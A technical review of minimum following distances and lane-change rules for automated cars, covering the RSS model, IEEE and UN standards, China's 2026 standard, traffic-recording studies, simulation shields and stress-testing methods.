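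Hasuo separates this into two requirements. The first is that the proper response prevents a collision if the other drivers behave responsibly. The second is that the automated car itself behaves responsibly, so that others can rely on it. Hasuo proves the first requirement for two cars in one lane, but gives only an informal argument for the second. Principles such as not cutting in recklessly have no exact general definition, so compliance can't be proved until someone writes them as formulas for a particular situation.

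The claim that a car never causes a collision therefore depends on how the rules define a cause. Suppose an automated car brakes at 7 m/s² for no reason, and a driver who was following too closely hits it. If the automated car's braking limit, b_f, is 8 m/s², it has stayed within that limit, and the driver behind is to blame under RSS. But the automated car can still have broken traffic law, because the Vienna convention forbids drivers to brake abruptly unless safety requires it.

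### When the assumptions fail

| What goes wrong | Proofs that cover it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The car reacts late | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues; Strauss and Mitsch; Loos and colleagues | Only up to the assumed delay |
| The sensors miss a vehicle | None | Linker covers unknown braking distances, but not unseen cars |
| The car ahead brakes harder than assumed | Hilscher and colleagues | Only if reservations cover the whole stopping distance, including the reaction |
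| Another driver cuts in too close | None | RSS assigns the blame but can't always prevent the collision |
| The road is more slippery than assumed | None | Lower braking limits help if the engineer sets them in advance |
| Something happens between time steps | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues; Strauss and Mitsch; Fabiani and Grammatico | Fabiani and Grammatico only for cars that stay in their lane |
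| A lane change takes several seconds | Hilscher and colleagues; Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Hilscher and colleagues assume a maximum duration |

Small measurement errors are easy to allow for if they have a known limit. If the sensors may overestimate the gap by 2 metres, the car can keep 2 metres more. If they may report 31 m/s for a front car travelling at 30 m/s, the RSS distance must be 3.8 metres longer when b_f is 8 m/s². A larger margin doesn't help with a vehicle the sensors have missed entirely, because the software doesn't calculate a gap for it.

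Errors in the assumed grip can be much larger. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the rear car in the 103-metre example can brake at only about 2 m/s², so its braking distance grows from 128 metres to 261. The formula is still correct, but it assumes the car can brake at b_r, which it no longer can.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish the safety of a car's decisions from the reliability of the hardware and software that carry them out, and their proof covers only the decisions. If the brakes fail, the car can choose the proper response and still crash.

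After a cut-in, the car behind can sometimes return to a state that the proof covers. Suppose a car cuts in 40 metres ahead of another, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and RSS requires a gap of 103 metres. If the follower holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 4 m/s² while the car ahead holds its speed, the gap grows and the required distance shrinks until both are about 46 metres, 2.8 seconds after the cut-in. Until then, the proof doesn't rule out a collision if the car ahead brakes hard.

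## How do standards and regulators justify the rules and their numbers?

A proof can show that a gap is long enough if the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², but the choice of 8 m/s² has to be justified separately. Standards bodies and regulators justify their rules and numbers on four grounds: physics, the behaviour one can reasonably expect from other road users, the performance of a competent and careful driver, and the acceptable amount of disruption to traffic.

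Physics determines the form of the rule. Strauss and Mitsch proved that the RSS gap is the shortest safe one for given inputs, but changing only the assumed braking moved that gap from 20 metres to 159. Tyres and road surfaces limit how hard a car can brake. Even so, if some cars can brake at 10 m/s², physics does not determine whether the driver behind should prepare for 6, 8 or 10.

### Which behaviour is reasonably foreseeable?

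The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, covers these inputs in standard 2846, which it describes as a minimum set of assumptions and scenarios that developers must consider when they build a safety-related model, such as RSS, into an automated driving system (IEEE, 2022). In a progress report from the drafting stage, IEEE (2021) gives examples of these assumptions, which concern other road users' speed, heading, rate of turning, braking capability and response time.

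The standard sets no universal values for these properties. A developer has to assume some limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, but can choose that limit. This makes sense because braking varies so much between vehicles and road conditions, but it also means that two developers can follow the standard and arrive at very different gaps.

A companion document, IEEE 3321, *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, explains how to choose the values. Under it, developers start from the type of scenario, the road and the objects that matter for safety, and update their assumptions as the situation unfolds. They then validate the assumptions by comparing the safety model's output with a performance target.

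Someone still has to choose that target. Suppose an engineer has records of 100,000 hard stops, of which 1,000 were harder than 8 m/s² and ten were harder than 10 m/s². Assuming braking of up to 10 m/s² instead of 8 covers another 990 stops, and in the earlier example it lengthens the gap from 103 metres to 114. The engineer can't tell from the records whether the extra protection is worth 11 more metres of road behind every car.

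The IEEE working group's own page, *WG*, also excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard and warns that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer could make sensible assumptions about braking and still build a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

The 2025 amendment, 2846a, adds scenarios involving lane changes and further types of road user. IEEE's project description gives merging lanes as an example of a change in road layout, and a lane change as an example of another road user's behaviour. The project also covers guidelines for combining simple scenarios into more complex ones. A developer might use these to build the case where two cars head for the same space in a middle lane.

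However, according to the project description, the amendment does not prescribe how the automated car should behave in these scenarios. A developer must allow for a neighbouring vehicle changing lanes, but the amendment sets no minimum distance and no rule about who gives way. Publication has also been slow. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft was on sale and the formal version was due that summer.

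### What would a careful driver do?

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping limits how hard a lane change can force the driver behind to brake. It also covers cut-ins by other drivers. The automated car must not cause a collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation uses a simulated driver to decide which collisions are preventable, and the automated car must avoid a collision if the simulated driver would have avoided it. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), a study of this method, explains that the method sets benchmarks for cut-ins, cut-outs (in which the car ahead leaves the lane and may reveal an obstacle) and braking by the car ahead.

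One of the simulated drivers in the regulation reacts in fixed stages to a cut-in. The driver notices when the other car's centre is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose this driver is travelling at 15 m/s and a car at 10 m/s starts to cut in. The gap shrinks by 5.75 metres before the driver brakes, and by another 3 metres before the speeds match. The driver therefore avoids a collision if the gap was at least 8.8 metres when the other car crossed the 37.5-centimetre threshold.

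The original version of the regulation, which applied only up to 60 km/h, also contains a direct formula. The automated car must avoid a collision with a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, is more than:

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Multiplying this time by the closing speed gives a distance, which is 3.8 metres in the example. This is the distance the cars close in 0.35 seconds, plus the distance they close while the automated car brakes at 6 m/s² to the other car's speed. The regulation measures the distance when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, and applies the formula only if the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

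Whether the formula or the simulated driver sets the stricter standard depends on how quickly the other car moves sideways. If a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide moves sideways at 1 m/s, it takes about 0.8 seconds to get from the simulated driver's threshold to the point where the formula applies, and the gap shrinks by 3.9 metres in that time. The formula then requires the automated car to avoid a collision if the gap at the threshold was more than 7.7 metres, which is stricter than the simulated driver's 8.8 metres. At half that sideways speed, the formula's distance grows to 11.6 metres while the simulated driver's stays at 8.8, so the simulated driver becomes the stricter standard. The same regulation can therefore give two different answers about whether a collision was preventable.

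*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes a second simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which represents defensive driving by braking comfortably early on to avoid harsh braking later. "Fuzzy" means that the model uses degrees of danger instead of a single threshold. For example, if it treated a gap of 70 metres as fully safe and one of 30 metres as fully unsafe, it would brake at about half the comfortable rate when the gap was 50 metres. A driver who has already slowed down when the danger becomes serious can avoid some collisions that a driver who has better brakes but starts braking later cannot.

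The result also depends on how engineers simplify a real cut-in for simulation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found this by comparing the models' performance in situations recorded on real roads and in simplified versions of them. For example, a real driver may brake while cutting in, but a simulation that gives that car a constant speed leaves out the braking. It can therefore classify a collision as preventable when the recorded one was not.

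*Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) notes that the regulation's scenarios begin when the lane change begins, whereas its own begin a few seconds earlier. Careful drivers do much of their collision avoidance in those seconds. Someone who sees a car catching up with a lorry in the next lane may ease off before the car starts to move over. The simulated driver can't do this because it reacts only after 37.5 centimetres of sideways movement, so the benchmark may class some collisions as unavoidable when a careful person would have prevented them.

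Regulators also have to decide whether the automated car must match the driver in every situation or only overall. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles such as shuttles on fixed routes, defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose that over some distance manual driving leads to 10 cut-in collisions and 10 others, while an automated vehicle has 14 cut-in collisions and 2 others. The automated vehicle has fewer collisions in total, 16 instead of 20, but a test based on preventable cut-ins could still reject it because it handles cut-ins worse.

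### How much disruption can traffic bear?

The fourth ground is traffic flow, which limits how cautious the rules can be. In the earlier example, cautious RSS values would reduce the flow in a full motorway lane to about 1,000 cars an hour, so a regulator who considered only collisions could approve cars that nearly stop traffic. The draft UN rules on automated driving therefore prohibit unreasonable disruption to traffic.

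GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a clarification of that phrase that British officials proposed in April 2026. Under the clarification, it is normal interaction that other road users may have to adjust their speed when an automated car joins from a slip road, slows for traffic lights or waits to turn. This protects an automated car that merges as other drivers do. But the clarification doesn't limit how hard others may have to brake, whereas Regulation 79 set a limit of 3 m/s² for lane changes. Slowing by 2 m/s to let one car in is normal, but if every tenth car on a busy motorway makes another driver do so, a queue may form.

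### The 2026 United Nations rules

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first worldwide rules for complete automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, as Gardner (2026) reports in *UN automated driving regulation*. The rules take two legal forms because countries approve vehicles in different ways.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains that each member is expected to begin incorporating such a regulation into its own rules, but may decline and give its reasons in writing. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, who recognise one another's vehicle approvals. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect under this procedure before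 the end of January 2027. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both rest on performance and evidence. NHTSA's list of the draft's contents includes the driving task, interaction with users, the manufacturer's safety management, testing, a safety case and monitoring after deployment, but no minimum gap or lane-change distance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

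A June 2025 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025), would have merged the requirements on speed and distance into a general duty to adapt driving to the conditions. That duty resembles Article 13 of the Vienna Convention, except that the manufacturer rather than the driver judges what distance is enough and must defend that judgement in advance.

The measure of safety is again a competent and careful human driver. In the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this driver is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it. They may compare the car with a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or with descriptions of careful behaviour, or combine the two. The guidance does not favour any of these approaches. Two manufacturers could therefore use different drivers as their standard, one who brakes late and hard and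 one who eases off early.

The drafters are still working on the assessment of competent and careful driving, which is on the agenda GlobalAutoRegs lists for a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the start of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

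### China's mandatory standard

China published its own standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, to take effect on 1 July 2027. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, it replaces a recommended standard from 2024, and automated vehicles must meet it to be sold. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not, but excludes automated parking.

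The central requirement of China's mandatory standard for autonomous vehicles is a level of performance. *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, quotes the industry ministry's criterion that the system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver and must not pose unreasonable risks. IGARR's *China* (2026), written while the standard awaited approval, reported that authorities would assess a safety case and carry out conformity tests. In January, China's delegate told a UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

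A fixed gap could still enter the approval process through traffic law. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide, describes a draft mandatory test of compliance with traffic rules that officials opened for comment in September 2026. A proposed revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would require manufacturers and importers to pass such a test before producing or importing an automated vehicle. China's existing traffic regulations require drivers on motorways to keep at least 100 metres from the car ahead when travelling faster than 100 km/h. If the test includes that rule, a safety case that justifies a 60-metre gap would not be enough. The 100-metre minimum is close to the 103 metres that RSS gives at 108 km/h with cautious values.

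### Fixed numbers or a safety case?

Supporters of performance requirements can point to calculations by Koopman and colleagues, which showed that no fixed distance suits every road. Under these requirements, a manufacturer can adapt the gap to the road surface and the car's brakes, and can justify a shorter gap if the car responds faster. Gardner describes the UN rules as technology-neutral and supportive of innovation for similar reasons. The European Commission requires documentation from manufacturers in addition to its performance requirements and tests, because automated driving systems are too complex for any practical set of tests to cover everything they may meet.

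Data on real crashes support some caution about relying on distance alone. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving, using a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that distance ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 times in 100. Distance is therefore a useful warning sign, but it is too weak a measure for a regulator to treat every car that keeps a certain distance as safe.

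The best argument for fixed numbers is that others can check them. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly investigates once they are on the road. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a formality, and the manufacturer alone would decide whether its car was safe enough. A British paper from September 2026 gives this concern some support. It identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement.

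Numerical rules also become more useful as the software becomes harder to inspect. Japan has asked the UN group to examine end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because their reasoning is hard to reconstruct after an accident. An inspector can measure whether such a car kept 40 metres from the car ahead without knowing why, but a manufacturer making a safety case has to argue that the model will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

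Some numbers have to be common to all manufacturers, because a car's safe following distance depends on how hard the car ahead can brake. Suppose one manufacturer's car may brake at up to 8 m/s², but a second manufacturer assumes that cars ahead never brake harder than 6 m/s². With the earlier values, the second manufacturer's car follows at 84 metres when the safe gap is 103 metres. Each safety case is internally consistent, but the cars can collide even if both behave as promised. This is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values.

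It would therefore be reasonable for regulators to fix the limits that other drivers rely on, such as the hardest braking a follower must allow for and the hardest a lane change may impose on the driver behind. Manufacturers could justify the rest, including their cars' response times and how they adjust the gap in rain or snow. Engineers have to turn performance requirements into numbers anyway to program them. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles*, study motorway lane changes and find that even rules written in formal logic may contain vague conditions and lack values. Industry standards can supply some of the detail. ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, has published requirements and test procedures for discretionary lane changes by Level 3 motorway systems.

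### Who proposes the numbers?

Many of the people who write these rules work for companies that the rules will affect. RSS, which Weast proposed as a benchmark for regulators, comes from Mobileye, a company that sells driving technology. All eight voting members of the IEEE working group in May 2026 were companies, including Waymo and Zoox, which run automated taxis, and Nvidia and Qualcomm, which sell chips for cars. Government agencies attended only occasionally, as observers.

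These companies have the test data and the engineers, so a standard written without them would probably be worse. Their commercial interests matter more for the values than for the formulas, which anyone can check, as Strauss and Mitsch did for RSS. A company whose cars respond in 0.3 seconds benefits if regulators allow shorter gaps for faster responses, while a company whose cars respond more slowly benefits if every car must keep the same two-second gap. Assuming that the front car cannot brake very hard allows a shorter gap, which suits any manufacturer that wants its cars to keep up in dense traffic, but the occupants of both cars bear the risk that the assumption is wrong. Regulators who adopt an industry value can reduce this problem by requiring the company to publish the braking and response-time data behind it.

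## What have tests shown?

Regulators can compare a company's braking and response-time values with recordings of ordinary traffic, which show the gaps people keep. They can also ask for simulations and crash records. A machine-checked proof, such as the one by Strauss and Mitsch, covers every situation its model allows, so tests are mainly useful for checking whether real cars and traffic fit the model and how planners without a proof behave.

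### Gaps in recorded traffic

Several studies of motorway gaps use highD, a set of vehicle tracks recorded by drone over German motorways. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned German motorway law into formulas that a computer can check, then applied them to more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, mostly from highD. Of these vehicles, 62.9% kept the required distance from the vehicles ahead, about 78% kept to the speed rules, and 37% obeyed every rule tested.

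The distance rule in this test was lenient. It assumed that the follower takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 10 m/s², while the vehicle ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s². Two vehicles at 30 m/s need a gap of only 11 metres under this rule, compared with 103 metres under RSS with cautious values. Drivers also had three seconds to restore the distance after another vehicle cut in. Overtaking may explain some of the breaches. A car at 35 m/s behind a lorry at 25 m/s needs a gap of 42 metres, so a driver who gets closer than that before pulling out breaks the rule.

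*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) measures the share of time that drivers are too close, rather than the share of drivers who are ever too close. In recordings of merging traffic, using a response time of one second, it found that drivers were too close about 8% of the time at the German site and 4% at the Chinese one.

These two ways of counting can give very different figures for the same traffic. Suppose a drone records ten cars for ten seconds each, and four of them are too close for two seconds each. Then 40% of the cars break the rule, but for only 8% of the total recorded time.

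In the merging recordings from both Germany and China, about one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. This fits the earlier calculation that traffic with two-second gaps leaves too little room for a car that follows RSS. But only about 1% of vehicles at the German site and just over 2% at the Chinese site broke the zipper rule, under which vehicles from a lane that is ending take turns with those in the next lane.

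High compliance can also mean that a rule never applied. In the study by Maierhofer and colleagues, every vehicle obeyed the rule on forming an emergency lane in a traffic jam, because the recordings contained no traffic jams. The 2020 study of merging traffic avoids this problem for lane changes by counting only the moments when a vehicle crosses a lane line. Unsafe lane changes would have seemed negligible if they had been counted over the whole recording.

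The required distance varies as much between studies as compliance does. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a three-second rule, or 90 metres at 30 m/s, to American recordings. Drivers fell short of it by around 10% on average. That could mean that everyone kept about 2.7 seconds, or that one driver in five kept 1.5 seconds and the rest complied, which would be much more dangerous.

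*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) instead uses RSS values chosen to match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. With a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², the RSS distance is 48 metres at 100 km/h and 53 metres at 108 km/h. That is about half the cautious distance and almost five times the distance that Maierhofer and colleagues required. A claim that drivers "break RSS" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the values used.

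### Does a short gap predict a crash?

Most breaches are harmless. If each of the 2,500 vehicles was in view for ten seconds at 30 m/s, the recordings cover about 750 kilometres of driving, far too little to expect a crash.

A short gap can be a useful warning even if it rarely precedes a crash. In a hypothetical case, drivers are too close 8% of the time overall and 96% of the time just before a crash, so a driver who is too close has twelve times the average risk. If one moment in a million comes just before a crash, then about one in 83,000 of the moments when a driver is too close does.

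RSS allows for sudden hard braking, which is rare, and isn't designed to predict crashes. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated such braking, with a remotely driven car losing its connection and stopping in front of a human driver. When that driver took 2.5 seconds to react, up to 86% of the simulated scenarios ended in a rear-end collision. The figure fell to 37% when the car braked half as hard, and to 19% when the reaction time was also cut to 2 seconds.

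These percentages apply only to the scenarios the researchers selected, so they don't measure the risk in ordinary traffic. But they show how much a following vehicle's safety can depend on an event that a short recording is unlikely to contain. The researchers also warn that a car that brakes more gently takes longer to stop and may hit something in front of it.

Average time to collision can also be misleading. *A Finite-Sampling, Operational Domain Specific, and Provably Unbiased Connected and Automated Vehicle Safety Metric* (2021) compared car and truck drivers in highD who were following another vehicle at 20 to 35 m/s. Car drivers had the shorter average time to collision, but the study's own measure rated truck drivers as more dangerous, which agrees better with death rates per mile. Long times to collision are a poor guide to danger but can greatly raise an average. For example,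 a driver whose times are 2 and 100 seconds has a higher average than one whose times are both 20 seconds, but is in more danger at the worst moment.

Whether a gap is dangerous also depends on the situation. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) note in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* that a time to collision of 3 seconds can be dangerous at motorway speeds but normal in a cooperative lane change. They therefore estimate how unusual a distance is in its context. A distance of 15 metres is a serious warning if drivers in similar conditions get that close once in 5,000 encounters, but not if they do so once in ten. The method was trained on lane changes from German motorways and still gave effective warnings when tested on near-crashes from an American study. A method like this could improve a warning system, but it measures how unusual a gap is, and a gap that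 most drivers keep may still be too short for a sudden stop.

The same difficulty arises when engineers choose RSS values to fit human driving, as Huang, Elli and colleagues do in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*. Values chosen this way can help an automated car fit in with traffic. But if an engineer picks values that 95% of recorded drivers satisfy, the 5% breach rate follows from that choice and does not show whether the rule separates safe driving from dangerous driving.

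*Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, a study by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV) and Dresden University of Technology, compared accidents attributed to insufficient distance in crash records with other accidents. A rise in such accidents was one reason for the study. Crash records show that short gaps contribute to crashes, but researchers can't calculate the risk of a given gap from these records alone because they omit drivers who kept the same gap and didn't crash.

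### Simulated cars with and without a safety rule

*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) compares simulations of the same traffic with and without a safety rule. The connected automated vehicles learn when to change lanes by trial and error, in moderately dense traffic with few safe opportunities to do so. The learning method rewards behaviour that pushes them towards short gaps. To enforce the safety rule, a "shield" can override their choices to keep them at least half a second behind the vehicle ahead.

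No vehicle with the shield crashed or broke the half-second limit in any of the evaluations, which the researchers repeated with three different random starting points for training. Without the shield, vehicles often broke the limit, and some crashed. This is good evidence that the shield enforces its rule on a planner that has learned to ignore it.

It is weaker evidence that a half-second gap is enough. At equal speeds, the follower still has to start braking within that half-second and brake at least as hard as the vehicle ahead.

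The short limit also means that the rule reduces traffic flow less. A lane of 4.5-metre cars travelling at 30 m/s with half-second gaps of 15 metres could carry about 5,500 cars an hour, compared with about 1,000 at the cautious RSS distance. If a safety rule hardly slows traffic in a simulation, the reason may therefore be the short gap it requires. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that automated cars can obey the law and still fit in with traffic because they react faster than people. Their short distance also depends on braking at 10 m/s², which a wet road would not allow.

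Some monitors learn to recognise danger instead of checking a distance. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) added two such monitors to UniAD, a driving system in which neural networks handle everything from perception to planning. The researchers ran 20 combinations of scene and scenario 50 times each, and the car braked whenever the monitor raised an alarm. One monitor reduced the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%, and the other to 26.5%.

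The better monitor's collision rate was 0.6% with stationary objects and 14.8% with vehicles approaching from the side. It must have been much higher in the remaining scenarios, where another vehicle approaches head-on. The study notes that a car may detect a fast oncoming vehicle too late to brake for it, and a distance rule would have the same problem.

UniAD on its own hit stationary objects more often than a much simpler baseline did. The researchers conclude that its planner fails to respond properly to what its perception system has detected. A separate checker can correct this fault because the information is already in the system. The tests support having a checker, but they don't show what it should check, because they don't compare the learned monitor with the RSS distance.

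Counting only these collisions also favours a monitor that brakes too often, and even a car that never moved would score very well in many scenarios. None of the three scenario types has a driver close behind the car, but the remote-driving simulations show what can happen to a driver in that position when the car ahead stops suddenly. A fuller test would put a vehicle behind the car, count false alarms and report the average speed.

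Safety rules can also affect how a planner learns. In *Attention and Risk-Aware Decision Framework for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), a filter predicts the path of each lane change and rejects the change if the car would come too close to the vehicle behind in the target lane. This avoids training runs that would end in crashes. But a planner trained only with the filter may have learned little about the moves the filter blocks, so engineers should also test the planner with the filter off before relying on the planner alone.

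### Searching for failures

Most of the driving in random simulations is uneventful. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. Engineers had already used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) adapted it in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* to find failures that were the automated car's fault.

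In their main example, a car approaches a crossing while a pedestrian walks across. The car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from traffic ahead. The search works as follows:

1. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances for the next time step. These are the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed.
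2. The simulator moves everything forward by one step and reports whether the car has failed, for example by hitting the pedestrian.
3. The algorithm loses points for each unlikely disturbance. If the run ends without a failure, it loses another 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian.
4. The algorithm adjusts its choices and tries again.

The best score goes to a failure that takes only small, plausible disturbances to cause. Engineers don't need to know how the car's software works to run the search, so they can use it on a system they can't inspect.

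A weakness of the basic version is that the easiest way to cause a collision is often to have the pedestrian walk into the car. Corso and colleagues used RSS to exclude such cases, counting a collision as a failure only if the car failed to make the proper response in more than a chosen share of the time steps.

They then sampled 1,000 runs from each version of the search and examined the collisions. In the basic version, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS condition, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, measurement errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it. An engineer can fix that problem, but no change to the software prevents someone from walking into the side of a car that is already braking.

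Corso and colleagues use RSS to judge the car's behaviour, not to control it. Their judgement depends on the parameter values they choose. They set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts without delay, and they warn that in industrial use these values will affect which failures the search finds.

They also tackled a second weakness, that the search keeps finding the same failure. In a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, they gave extra points for failures that differed from earlier ones. Each search returned 25 failures, where a failure meant coming within half a metre:

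| Type of failure | Basic search | Search for varied failures |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| A car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The last row concerns the minimum gap. The second car starts 17 metres behind the first and travels at 12.5 m/s, which is 1.4 m/s faster. With the cautious values used earlier, RSS would require a gap of 32 metres, so a car following RSS would have to brake from the start. The basic search never found this problem, which is a reason not to treat a long list of similar failures as thorough testing.

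Later searches reward breaches of RSS directly. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot, 2020), an algorithm chooses a pedestrian's speed at each step while a car with a simple collision-avoidance system approaches. The algorithm gains 2 points for each step in which the car is closer than the RSS distance and loses 2 when it is farther. It gets no points for a collision, which ends the run, so this search favours long breaches over crashes.

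Karunakaran and colleagues also estimate how likely the car is to behave safely by dividing the number of successful runs by the total. The result depends on which cases the search chooses. Suppose a car fails in one in a thousand ordinary encounters, but the search steers half its runs towards those failures. The car would then seem to fail about half the time. A search like this is good at finding failures, but to estimate how often they would happen on the road, engineers also have to correct for how the search chose its cases.

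The distance used in the reward also affects what the reward can detect. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) uses only the RSS distance along the road, so that part of its reward can't detect two cars drifting together sideways. *GENESIS-RL* (2024) adds up how far a car falls short of a simplified RSS distance over 50 runs. The simplified distance assumes that the car reacts instantly and that both cars brake at 5 m/s². Under these assumptions, a car at 30 m/s needs a 50-metre gap behind one at 20 m/s, but no gap behind one at the same speed. Two cars could therefore travel one metre apart at 30 m/s without adding anything to the total.

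*ScenePilot* (2026) also removes the response time and the cautious braking values, but it does so to calculate the distance at which a collision becomes physically unavoidable. Like Koopman and colleagues, it includes a separate condition for a rear car with better brakes. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². The physical limit is then about 17 metres, whereas RSS with cautious values requires 134. If a test starts with a gap of 60 metres, the car is closer than RSS allows but can still avoid a crash, so a collision would reveal a fault in its planner. Below 17 metres, even perfect braking could not prevent a crash, so it is more useful to examine how the car got that close.

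### Crash types and fleet records

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* compares the rules with how real crashes begin. It starts from 37 scenarios that NHTSA, the American regulator, derived from 2004 crash data. These cover 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye left out scenarios with only one road user, such as a vehicle failure, and worked out who would be to blame under RSS in the rest.

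Mobileye argues that people would reach the same verdicts as the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules. This is a useful check that the rules cover common situations, but the company that developed them did the analysis on paper. It didn't measure how many of those crashes a car following RSS would have avoided.

Fleet records include real crashes. Waymo reports that its driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is strong evidence about the cars as a whole, but the lower crash rate can't be credited to the minimum gap or any other single rule, because the cars also differ from human drivers in sensors, attention, speed and choice of route.

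Dividing the crashes by type would only partly help. If a fleet rarely runs into the car ahead, the reason could be a longer gap, a faster response or a lower speed. If other drivers rarely run into the fleet's cars from behind, the reason may be smoother braking, since the other driver sets that gap. Sideswipes are just as ambiguous, because a car can avoid them by checking the next lane carefully or by changing lanes less often.

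To isolate the effect of the gap, a company would have to run otherwise identical cars with different gaps on the same roads. Suppose cars with the shorter gap have 0.2 rear-end injury crashes per million miles, and the longer gap prevents a fifth of them. Each group would need to drive about 1.8 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Near-crashes are more frequent, so a test that counted them would need less driving, but researchers would first have to establish that near-crashes predict crashes.

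A test track allows a more direct comparison because engineers can repeatedly make the front car brake at a chosen rate and measure whether the follower stops in time at each gap. This tests the follower's actual response time and brakes. Track tests can't show how often other drivers brake that hard, so traffic recordings are still needed.

### Does any test isolate a lane swap?

There is little direct evidence about simultaneous lane swaps. In Mobileye's cut-in and drifting scenarios, only one car moves sideways. The 2020 study of merging traffic uses a check of the distance to the vehicle behind, and the 2025 lane-change filter covers a front vehicle, a rear vehicle and one car changing lanes between them. Several vehicles can change lanes in the simulations with the half-second shield, but the reported safety measure, the time gap to another vehicle, doesn't separate swaps from other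 conflicts. The planners' simulations include cars that start side by side, but they don't compare runs with and without the ban on swaps.

Recordings of human drivers are unlikely to fill this gap in the evidence, because drivers who can see each other side by side rarely try to swap lanes. A recording with no swaps can't test a rule about them, just as the recordings with no traffic jams couldn't test the emergency-lane rule, even though everyone in them obeyed it.

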